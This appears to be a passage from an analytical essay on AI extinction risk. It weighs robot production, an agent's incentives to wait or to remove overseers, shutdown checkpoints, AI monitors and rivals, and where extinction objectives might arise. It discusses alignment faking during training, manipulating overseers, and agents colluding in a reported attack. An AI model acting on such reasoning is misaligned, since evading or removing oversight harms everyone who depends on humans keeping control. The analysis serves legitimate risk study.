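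Humanoid robots come closer to a general replacement for human workers, but few exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The market researcher Counterpoint counted slightly more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone and over 38,000 in the first nine months, as reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Such counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists figures of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000, and the highest covers only Chinese makers. Much of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues, so it is weak evidence that humanoids can do the work of miners or electricians.

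The software that controls robots improved abruptly in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September. Astra controls robot arms directly by specifying where the gripper should go, whereas earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions and left the movements to a specialised system (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). It briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for the purpose. In an Nvidia study, an agent running Astra succeeded at 74.8 percent of simulated tasks, compared with 51.0 percent for the specialised models (described in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

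Success rates in tests on physical robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks no model had completed in this test before.

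The first version was also slow and clumsy. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that this version put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a round puzzle in only 2 of 20. Each decision took about 18.6 seconds, and putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. By comparison, a station on a BMW production line has 37 seconds to load its parts.

That comparison matters more to a car maker than to a hostile agent. A robot that needs four hours to change a failed power supply could still keep a data centre running if failures are rare enough. Reliability is a bigger obstacle. If a repair had ten steps and the robot succeeded at each 41.2 percent of the time, it would complete all ten about once in 7,000 attempts. Retrying failed steps could raise that rate a lot, but some mistakes break the part.

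The number of robots also depends on factory capacity. Every major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that lowers a motor's speed and increases its turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as were produced in 2025. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

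Producing 10 million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those figures exclude the people who make the components. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers direct the expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which would speed up the expansion after the first few waves.

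Durability matters as much as output. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the number in working order settles at *P* × *L*. Ten million a year would sustain 50 million robots that last five years, but only about 190,000 that last a week. Lee names energy efficiency, reliability and the cost of repair as a second large obstacle, alongside the difficulty of matching human hands. He thinks humanoids are nowhere near matching the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

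### How long an agent would have to wait

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In his debate with Cotra, he gave such a population less than a 10 percent chance of existing within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never existing.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is the software, which could improve quickly and then run on whatever hardware factories already make. Lee gives more weight to the hardware and the slow work of deploying it. About six years ago, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but that still hasn't happened.

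Cotra also allows that a superintelligence could do without humanoid robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the machines could take decades to develop.

Cotra said to expect a later date if general-purpose robot control stagnated, but the autumn's results show progress. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen quickly, though from almost nothing. None of the autumn's tests measured how long a robot lasts or what it costs to repair, so they don't resolve Lee's doubts on those points.

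Other forecasts concern earlier milestones. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues later moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034 and gave no date for humanity's end. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Earlier automation of coding might lead to better robots sooner, but mining quartz would still take physical machines or human workers.

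An agent could wait for people to automate the economy for their own reasons. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to do this as soon as the technology allows. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It recommends, among other things, that manufacturers favour specialised robots over generally capable ones. Favouring specialised robots would also keep AI systems dependent on people for longer if those robots still needed a person for the last 1 percent of the work.

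Waiting is risky for the agent, because its developers may discover its objective, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. If the chance of this is 10 percent a year, the agent has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, by which time Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not, and a 0.5 percent chance of lasting Lee's 50 years. The yearly risk would be lower if the agent was careful or if its developers never looked for such an objective. An agent that expected to be replaced soon might act on a poor chance of success now rather than wait for a better one that it would probably not survive to use, especially if it did not care about its own survival.

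## Opposition, and taking control before killing

While an agent waited until it no longer needed people, they would keep improving their defences and building other AI systems. Its chance of success therefore depends on how capable it is relative to its opponents. A 2026 AI system would have had no equal in 1990, but in 2040 it might face thousands of better ones.

### How large a lead would be decisive

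Economists who study conflict often use a formula in which only the ratio of strengths matters. If the agent has strength *A* and all its opponents together have strength *B*, its chance of winning is

*A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*).

Doubling both strengths leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. The exponent *m* determines how much a lead in strength affects that chance. The weaker side often wins when *m* is low, but a side with even a modest lead nearly always wins when *m* is high.

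| Agent's strength compared with all its opponents | Chance of winning if *m* = 1 | Chance of winning if *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 percent greater | 52% | 72% |
| Twice as great | 67% | 99.9% |
| Ten times as great | 91% | Almost 100% |

Nobody knows *m* for a conflict between an AI and humanity. People who argue about AI takeover often disagree about it, though few put it that way.

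A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no opponent, or coalition of opponents, can stop its holder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Bostrom's definition requires enough of a lead for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the requirement that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely, and expresses doubt that such an advantage will be possible. An agent whose objective was human extinction could manage with less, because it would need its advantage only until the last person was dead.

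To get that far, the agent would need a large enough lead over its opponents, and enough time to turn that lead into machines, weapons or political control before they could catch up or strike back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher cited by Amadori and colleagues, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems rapidly build better successors. The advantage a lead gives depends heavily on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its nearest rival. A six-month lead is therefore a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

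Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead in AI capability would be enough to dominate opponents. They suggest that, on a numbered scale of capability, a system at level 30 might dominate opponents at level 15, but not opponents who are only slightly behind. Catching up is also often easier than leading, they argue, since followers can learn from the leader's systems. They allow that AI systems improving one another could open up a large gap, but add that people might then lose control of the leading system, so no country would hold the advantage. That is a good argument against a country racing for dominance, but not a reason to worry less about a hostile agent, which could hold the advantage itself.

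Even a large lead in software takes time to use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes extinction as a likely result of the current course of AI development, but it lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for any government that attempts it. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. Faster thinking would mainly shorten the design work, unless the AI found a weapon that needed little building or testing.

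The size of the world economy is another obstacle. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion, but the world now produces more than $100 trillion a year. Another participant replied that the project would not have to outproduce everyone, because a lead in the part of the economy that supports the main armies might be enough. I find this reply convincing but incomplete, because governments guard their armies more closely than any other part of the economy.

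Opponents who are falling behind can try to steal the leading system or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't currently prevent a determined state from doing either. Sabotage could work against a rival country or a hostile agent. Theft would narrow the gap between two countries, but it would be a poor defence against a hostile agent, because the thief would then have another copy of it.

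Nuclear weapons give weaker states another way to hold out. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to cancel their effect. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If a country with advanced AI tried to neutralise such weapons, its rivals would look for countermeasures, and Fearon thinks they would have many options even without advanced AI of their own. Some are very simple. For example, if a general chose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, the choice would follow no pattern, and no amount of intelligence would reveal it before the order went out.

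Fearon writes about states and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. His argument applies less well to those systems. A threat to destroy cities deters governments because they want their people to live, whereas an agent with an extinction objective might welcome the destruction. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction that the side willing to run the greater risk can win. An agent that doesn't mind how many people die could accept more risk than any government that does mind. People could still threaten the agent's hardware, as long as they knew where all of it was.

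### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, thinks the RAND study used the wrong test when it asked whether each method would kill everyone. Conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule. They show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless, and the rest of the population gives in. On this view, an AI would first have to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

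The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands then surrendered. The dead were about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people, and the same share of the world's population today would be about a million. If killing that many people were enough to gain control over humanity, taking over would be far easier than killing 8 billion people directly.

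The figure is slightly too low because it leaves out several thousand Dutch soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the fighting. With them included, it is still well under 0.1 percent, so the correction hardly affects the argument.

A bigger difficulty is that the bombing of Rotterdam did not give Germany control by itself. German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands and could occupy it afterwards, and more bombers were ready to attack other cities. Even then, the Dutch government escaped to London and kept its ships in the war. An AI that killed a million people from a data centre would have shown that it was dangerous, but it would have nobody on the ground to disarm soldiers, guard power stations or arrest people who disobeyed. It would also need the surrender of nearly 200 governments, nine of which have nuclear weapons.

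However, the occupation supports the Observatory in one respect. Germany governed the Netherlands largely through the existing Dutch civil service. An AI might likewise need only a small force of its own if enough people kept working for whoever was in charge.

The Dutch also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who are sure that surrender means death have no reason to surrender, however small their chance of surviving a fight. An agent that aimed to end humanity would therefore have to hide that aim or convince people that it would spare them. A promise to spare them would be hard to believe from an agent that was growing stronger every month, since it could later break the promise with little risk to itself. But some people might accept it anyway, or hope to be treated better than their neighbours.

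People can surrender without knowing what will follow. When the Netherlands surrendered in May 1940, nobody there could know that the occupiers would murder about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. Most of those killings came more than two years later, when the victims had very little chance to resist. But control doesn't guarantee that the killers will find everyone. The occupiers had population registers, police and years to search, and thousands of people still survived in hiding.

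People who expect an overwhelming lead often compare it to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country with the only superintelligence to "the Conquistadors". In Grace's discussion, one participant said that a few hundred Spaniards had defeated an empire of millions. Others answered that the Spanish owed much of their success to epidemics, and that large numbers of local people had fought on their side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between groups of humans, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

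This would give the agent the army it lacks, but it would also make the agent dependent on its allies. Critics of takeover scenarios doubt that text and video messages could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon's soldiers felt for him. A human figurehead might turn against the agent, and governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held. On the other hand, many people in history have ruled through a figurehead, and some people already form strong attachments to chatbots. No AI system has yet commanded anything like an army, so there is little evidence on either side.

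*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take control before killing everyone. Two systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of people side with them, and together they win a world war that kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live comfortably but have no say in security, so they don't notice the systems building a robot economy that doesn't need humans. Once it is complete, the systems kill everyone for raw materials. The steps are consistent with one another, but the story assumes that each one succeeds.

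Control would remove many of the obstacles to killing everyone. An agent that ruled the world could have factories built openly instead of hiding them. It could keep technicians at work while it built their replacements, and it could find out where people lived before it harmed any of them. If its control lasted, it would not need to hurry. The Observatory is right that the number of people an agent can kill at once is a poor measure of the danger. But Rotterdam doesn't establish that control would be easy to gain, because Germany already had an army that could take advantage of a surrender.

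### Chances to intervene

If control comes first, people have to stop the agent before they lose it, which may be long before anyone dies. Sceptics reply that they would have plenty of opportunities. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as an argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to:

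- build it;
- give up control of the resources it runs on;
- automate the whole economy;
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to switch it off once it became dangerous.

People could prevent the disaster by intervening at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker addresses the first when he says of a malevolent, all-powerful computer, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

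Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They expect it to make money, influence people and break into computer systems. By the time anyone tried to switch it off, it might have copies elsewhere, or power grids and banks might depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would do great damage. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before it was finished, and AI systems often develop abilities that their developers did not predict. All the developers would then have to hold back, and no leading laboratory did so when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause.

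I think they dismiss one of the later checkpoints too quickly. Money, influence and stolen access would not give an agent an economy that runs without people. Building one would take years and happen in plain view, but people may not want to stop it. Automation is profitable, so they may willingly build everything the agent needs.

The argument also depends on people using the opportunities they have. Having five opportunities instead of one helps a lot if people who miss the first might still take the second, but it hardly helps if the same mistake, such as trusting a system that has behaved well so far, makes them miss all five.

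*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the decision to switch an AI off as a game. The human authorities either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the authorities trust the AI, both sides do well when it cooperates, but it takes over when it fights. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, they needlessly lose its benefits. The paper concludes that if the AI would gain at least as much by fighting as by cooperating, and would rather fight than be switched off, the only stable outcome is conflict, in which the authorities try to shut the AI down and it fights back.

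An agent with extinction as its final objective gains nothing from lasting cooperation. It would cooperate only while waiting improved its chances, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its intentions. Rendall and colleagues describe how an AI and people may each have an incentive to strike first, because the AI expects people to shut it down and people expect the AI to become too strong. This can happen even if both would prefer peace, though an AI with an extinction objective would not.

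In the game, people know what the AI stands to gain. In reality they would have to act on a suspicion. If shutting down a harmless system costs *b*, and leaving a hostile one running costs *L*, they should shut it down once the probability that it is hostile exceeds

*b* / (*b* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *b*, that is about 0.1 percent. But a company would bear nearly all of *b* itself, while everyone in the world would share *L*, so a company that counted only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence.

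Experts disagree about whether such evidence would appear in time. Christiano wrote in 2014 that he would be quite surprised if the world was still unprepared when human-level AI began to look plausible. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that there will be another warning as clear as the July attack, since later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could paper over the problem.

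Governments could shorten the delay by preparing their response in advance. Barnett and Scher want them to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, before agreeing on whether to use it. Training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that tracking will get harder as developers learn to do the same work with less hardware.

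Societies can also make themselves harder to kill or subdue, for instance by storing food and keeping essential equipment that people can run by hand. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, suggests standards that would slow the spread of dangerous AI abilities while society becomes more resilient. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence, because some technologies seem much easier to use as weapons than to defend against.

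Their objection is strongest when the aim is to protect whole populations. Preventing extinction takes less, since a few thousand self-sufficient survivors might be enough. Refuges would be much less useful against an agent that already ruled the world, because it could keep searching for them for as long as it ruled.

### Rivals, monitors and allies

A hostile agent's opponents would have advanced AI too. Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk, part of which appears in Grace's discussion, that people probably couldn't monitor systems that think faster than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined many agents and humans living under a kind of constitution, each with an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules.

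Whether rival agents would have that interest depends on what they want. An agent whose final objective was extinction could offer its rivals all the land, energy and computers in return for their help, because it would have no use for these resources once everyone was dead. Agents that valued people or still needed their labour would have a reason to refuse. Agents that were indifferent to people might accept, or might fight the hostile agent for their own reasons and kill a great many bystanders, so agents could keep one another in check without keeping people safe.

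The attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated is the best evidence so far about collusion. It is discouraging because so many agents that were meant to work separately joined in. A reader's comment on METR's findings, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to take no part. A useful monitor would also have to report it. Because all the agents came from one company and faced the same test, their behaviour is weaker evidence about systems with different makers and different objectives.

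If one agent is far ahead of everyone else, the outcome depends mostly on that agent. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it, by definition. Opponents can affect the outcome only before then, while they can still close the gap or discover its objective.

A single hostile agent is much less likely to win when there are many others of similar strength. If ten equals united against it, it would have one tenth of their combined strength and, by the formula above, at most a 9 percent chance of winning for any *m* of 1 or more. But having more agents also makes it more likely that at least one is hostile. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of having an extinction objective, the chance that at least one had it would be 63 percent. The others would then have to notice the hostile agent and respond in time.

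That depends on the method of attack as well as the number of agents. Many watchful agents would be a strong defence against RAND's heating scenario, because they could see the factories and shut them down. They would be less help against an attack that did most of its damage before anyone understood it. Even then, the attacker would have to keep searching for survivors while equally capable agents hunted it.

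## Where an extinction objective would come from

The argument assumes that the agent has an extinction objective without explaining where the objective came from. A conditional claim can leave that out, but doing so obscures large differences between agents that would all cause human extinction. Some would want extinction itself, some would use it as a means to another goal, and some would cause it as a side effect they hardly noticed.

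### Goal, means or side effect

An agent might want extinction for its own sake. In *Agential Risks*, a survey of who might want to destroy humanity, Torres (2016) sees nothing incoherent in a superintelligent machine that believes God wants it to purify the Earth of people. Even this machine doesn't quite want extinction for its own sake, because if it wanted above all to obey God, it would stop once it believed that God no longer wanted this.

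Extinction might instead be a means to another goal. Torres imagines a superintelligence that exterminates humans to rid the world of human sadness. That objective doesn't strictly require extinction, because the machine could also try to make everyone happy. It would require extinction only if nothing else could work, for example if the machine had to keep sadness at exactly zero for ever. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes the general point that a goal can mention human welfare without needing any humans. For example, a world without people would perfectly satisfy an instruction to minimise human suffering.

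People might also die as a side effect. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, machines come to dominate the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than growing food. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other effects of the machine economy, such as pollution that doesn't harm machines.

The paperclip-making machine, probably the best-known example in this literature, could kill in either of the last two ways. People could die as a side effect if it takes apart everything within reach for raw material, or it could kill them as a means to its goal because they might switch it off.

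Only the agent that wants extinction for its own sake always has an extinction objective. The others could end humanity without one, but they would have less reason to kill the last survivors. Suppose 10,000 people are left on remote islands. A machine trying to avoid being switched off would hunt them only if the small risk they posed justified the effort, and a machine that needed farmland might never go there. A machine whose final objective was extinction would have to kill all 10,000. An agent that kills as a means or a side effect will therefore tend to leave survivors, unless it changes something that everyone depends on, as in RAND's heating scenario.

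### Who intends the killing

The computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort scenarios in their taxonomy by who intends to kill. Each scenario goes into the first category in this table that fits. If a terrorist directed an AI system at humanity, for example, the case would belong under individuals, not AI.

| Who intends to kill | Example | Who wants every human dead |
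|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the farmland | Nobody |
| States | Drone armies with fixed rules for retaliation turn border clashes into a world war | Nobody |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments attacks everyone but its own staff | Nobody |
| Individuals | Small groups with AI assistants come to see the end of humanity as desirable | The attackers |
| AI | Two AI systems seize power and later kill everyone for raw materials | The AI systems, as a means |

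The last column isn't part of the taxonomy, and it differs from the first because Critch and Tsimerman define intention broadly. They count an event as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. They borrow this from the law of homicide, where a killer who aims at one person and hits another is still a murderer. A state can therefore cause an "intentional omnicide" when its only goal is to defend its border.

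Critch and Tsimerman also count the death of almost everyone as omnicide. Their stories about farmland, drones and the robotics company end with most or almost all people dead, but some survive, so the stories would not meet a strict definition of omnicide. They offer the stories as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. If they are right about the range of possibilities, keeping extinction objectives out of AI systems would still leave several ways for AI to help kill most of humanity.

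### People who have wanted everyone dead

A cult or a lone misanthrope might build or steal a capable system and give it an extinction objective on purpose, so it matters how many people have ever wanted everyone dead.

Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and accept their own death. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to rule the world or change it and so need people in it. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to set off an apocalyptic war, but expected its own followers to survive. In 1997, 39 members of the American group Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft, but attacked nobody else.

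Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, look at a wider group, because they include people who would settle for the collapse of civilization. Among 8 billion people, they think, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, whether out of despair, delusion or some private system of belief. But an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and the members of a group usually have to share a motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman can name only three kinds of belief likely to bring a group to that point:

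- The world is corrupt, and someone has to destroy it so that a better one can replace it.
- The rest of nature can flourish only if humanity or its civilization goes.
- Reducing suffering matters more than anything else, so ending all human life would be a kindness. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this one.

Even people who would kill much of humanity for the sake of nature often want some people to survive. The radical environmental group RISE hoped to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries. The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto describes humans as an alien species to be removed from the planet, comes closer to wanting extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore separates aims from motives. Someone who acts for the sake of nature might aim to kill a large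 part of the population, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction, and only the last is an extinction objective.

Such people have also had nothing like the means they needed. Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, when the world population was about 5.7 billion. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because doing so would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support.

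This record is reassuring about people, but two of the reasons for it wouldn't apply to AI. An AI isn't human, so it could aim to kill every human without aiming to destroy itself. And a lone attacker with a sufficiently capable AI system wouldn't need to find others who shared the goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect the danger to depend on what it takes to build such a system. If it takes a huge data centre, most terrorists couldn't build one, though a radicalised employee with access to such a centre might. The attacker might also fail to give the system exactly the objective they intended.

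### What training would have to produce

If nobody chooses an extinction objective, training might still produce one by accident. The orthogonality thesis is often cited in support of this, but it is only about which agents are possible. Even if most possible objectives would lead to extinction, it wouldn't follow that training is likely to produce one, because training doesn't select objectives at random.

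In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow notes that if developers train a system for a task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind could want, but sets this worry aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case for instrumental convergence, but says he has given no reason to think that real systems will have anything like random goals.

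The size of the error in a trained system's values matters more than whether an error exists. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning values with learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Someone who tried to write down human values might leave out something just as important. A system that learned them from many examples would more likely get them slightly wrong, and Grace can't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic. People's values also differ, and most people don't regard that as a disaster. Nobody knows how large an error would have to be to cause a disaster.

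Thorstad also thinks the size of the error has received too little attention. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, meaning it had a goal people would not want it to have, but it would be harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their fate. The failures researchers have seen in training are much smaller. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

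Those agents were very simple. Thorstad argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake, because it can explain why keys are useless without chests. This is a good reply to the idea that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker reply to the idea that it would understand them and not care. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, recognised that the attack was wrong but went ahead.

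Grace describes one way the error could be very large. A system might realise it was in training and pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act on its own. Training would then reward the pretence and do little to change the system's real objective, which could be almost anything. Very few possible objectives are about human beings, so if the hidden objective were arbitrary, it would be far more likely to be unrelated to people. Any human extinction would then be a means to that objective or a side effect of pursuing it.

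### Whether an unrelated objective would lead to killing

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why an agent with an unrelated objective would still be dangerous. Gallow tests it on terms favorable to it, by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Each possible outcome gets a number for how well it would satisfy Sia, and the numbers are independent and spread symmetrically around the same average. So given any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Some desires even give Sia a reason to avoid usually helpful steps such as gathering resources, which would delay Sia if it wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

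Gallow does find that Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, to keep the desires it has, and to prefer options that lead to more choices later. The last bias can be strong. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of the next ten days, knows in advance what they all are, and can take only one. The chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so 90 percent of the time it waits.

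But an agent that prefers to have more choices doesn't necessarily prefer to stay alive. That preference would favour a round of Russian roulette that led to further choices over a safe option that led to none. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and some philosophers reject even the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

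Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. That seems right, but the model is less comforting than it sounds. If Sia had only two options, to exterminate people or to leave them alone, the chance of extermination would be 50 percent. If Sia can also care about its own actions, and not just their results, each of *n* options has a chance of at least

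1 / 2^(*n* − 1),

which is about 0.2 percent for ten options. That would be an alarming risk if one of the ten were extermination. Any comfort has to come from thinking that real systems won't have random desires, and Gallow ends by asking for empirical work on what they will want.

Tarsney rescues part of the convergence thesis. He counts one position as more powerful than another, roughly, if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of results. On several precise versions of this idea, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. The trouble is that many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers:

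- It can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, and each of the others then has a chance of about 8 percent.

Nobody can say which power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goal. For example, an agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome would do better to rule that outcome out, while an agent that cares only about achieving one outcome would do better to make it more likely.

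Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost anything could get almost exactly what it wanted. Agents with almost any goal would find such power attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to better predict the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of agents surrounded by strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky. This makes convergence most worrying in an agent already close to a decisive strategic advantage.

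Clark answers Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. Consider an agent whose goal requires it to keep working for some time. People can switch it off or change its goal while it works. If they would do so with probability *v*, and this would cost the agent an amount *L* of what it wants, its expected loss is

*d* = *v* × *L*.

Other things being equal, the agent does better if *v* is lower, whatever its goal, but only if it is settled, which Clark defines as seeing no value in correction. An agent that was unsure of its goal, or expected people to catch its mistakes, might prefer them to keep the switch. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled agents are.

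Clark also accepts that the argument yields an incentive and not a prediction. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove them. Compared with complying, removal has an expected value of

*q*(*d* − *S*) − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

Here *q* is the chance of success, *c* is what the agent gives up by trying, and *S* is what it loses when people no longer supply it with electricity, parts and labour. People detect the attempt with probability *p*, and detection raises the agent's expected loss from *d* to *d*′.

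Suppose an agent expects to lose 5 percent of its goal to the risk of being switched off, and would lose 60 percent without human labour. Removing people would then leave it 55 points worse off, even if the attempt used no resources and were certain to succeed. Now suppose robots have reduced the loss from going without human labour to 1 percent. Success would gain the agent 4 points, but an attempt that people detected could lose it the 95 percent it would otherwise expect to achieve. If people detect every failed attempt, trying is worthwhile only when success is more than 96 percent likely. These numbers are invented, but the calculation implies that self-sufficiency affects whether an agent would want to remove people as well as whether it could.

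Removing the people who could switch an agent off is also very different from killing everyone. Clark assumes, as an order-of-magnitude figure, that 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators. An agent that objected only to being switched off would have little reason to kill the other 8 billion, at least until they tried to take back control. Clark is more worried about quieter methods. An agent that sincerely wanted people to flourish could never gain by killing them all, but it might still manipulate its overseers into never using the switch, which would leave everyone alive but disempowered.

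Even a little concern for people might also be enough to stop an agent from killing them for a small gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about people in other countries. But states also hold back because war is expensive and their rivals can retaliate, so the comparison has limits.

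Most of this reasoning assumes an agent that consistently picks whatever serves its goal best. Grace doubts that developers will want to build one. A system could help make a chain of shops profitable by planning and forecasting much as a good manager does, without searching for strange new ways to raise profits or trying to take over the world economy. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means, and buyers of AI may feel the same. But developers also have some reason to build such an agent, because a system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective saves its owner effort.

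*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) fairly sums up the debate in saying that such critiques do not remove the safety concern but do change what researchers have to show by experiment.

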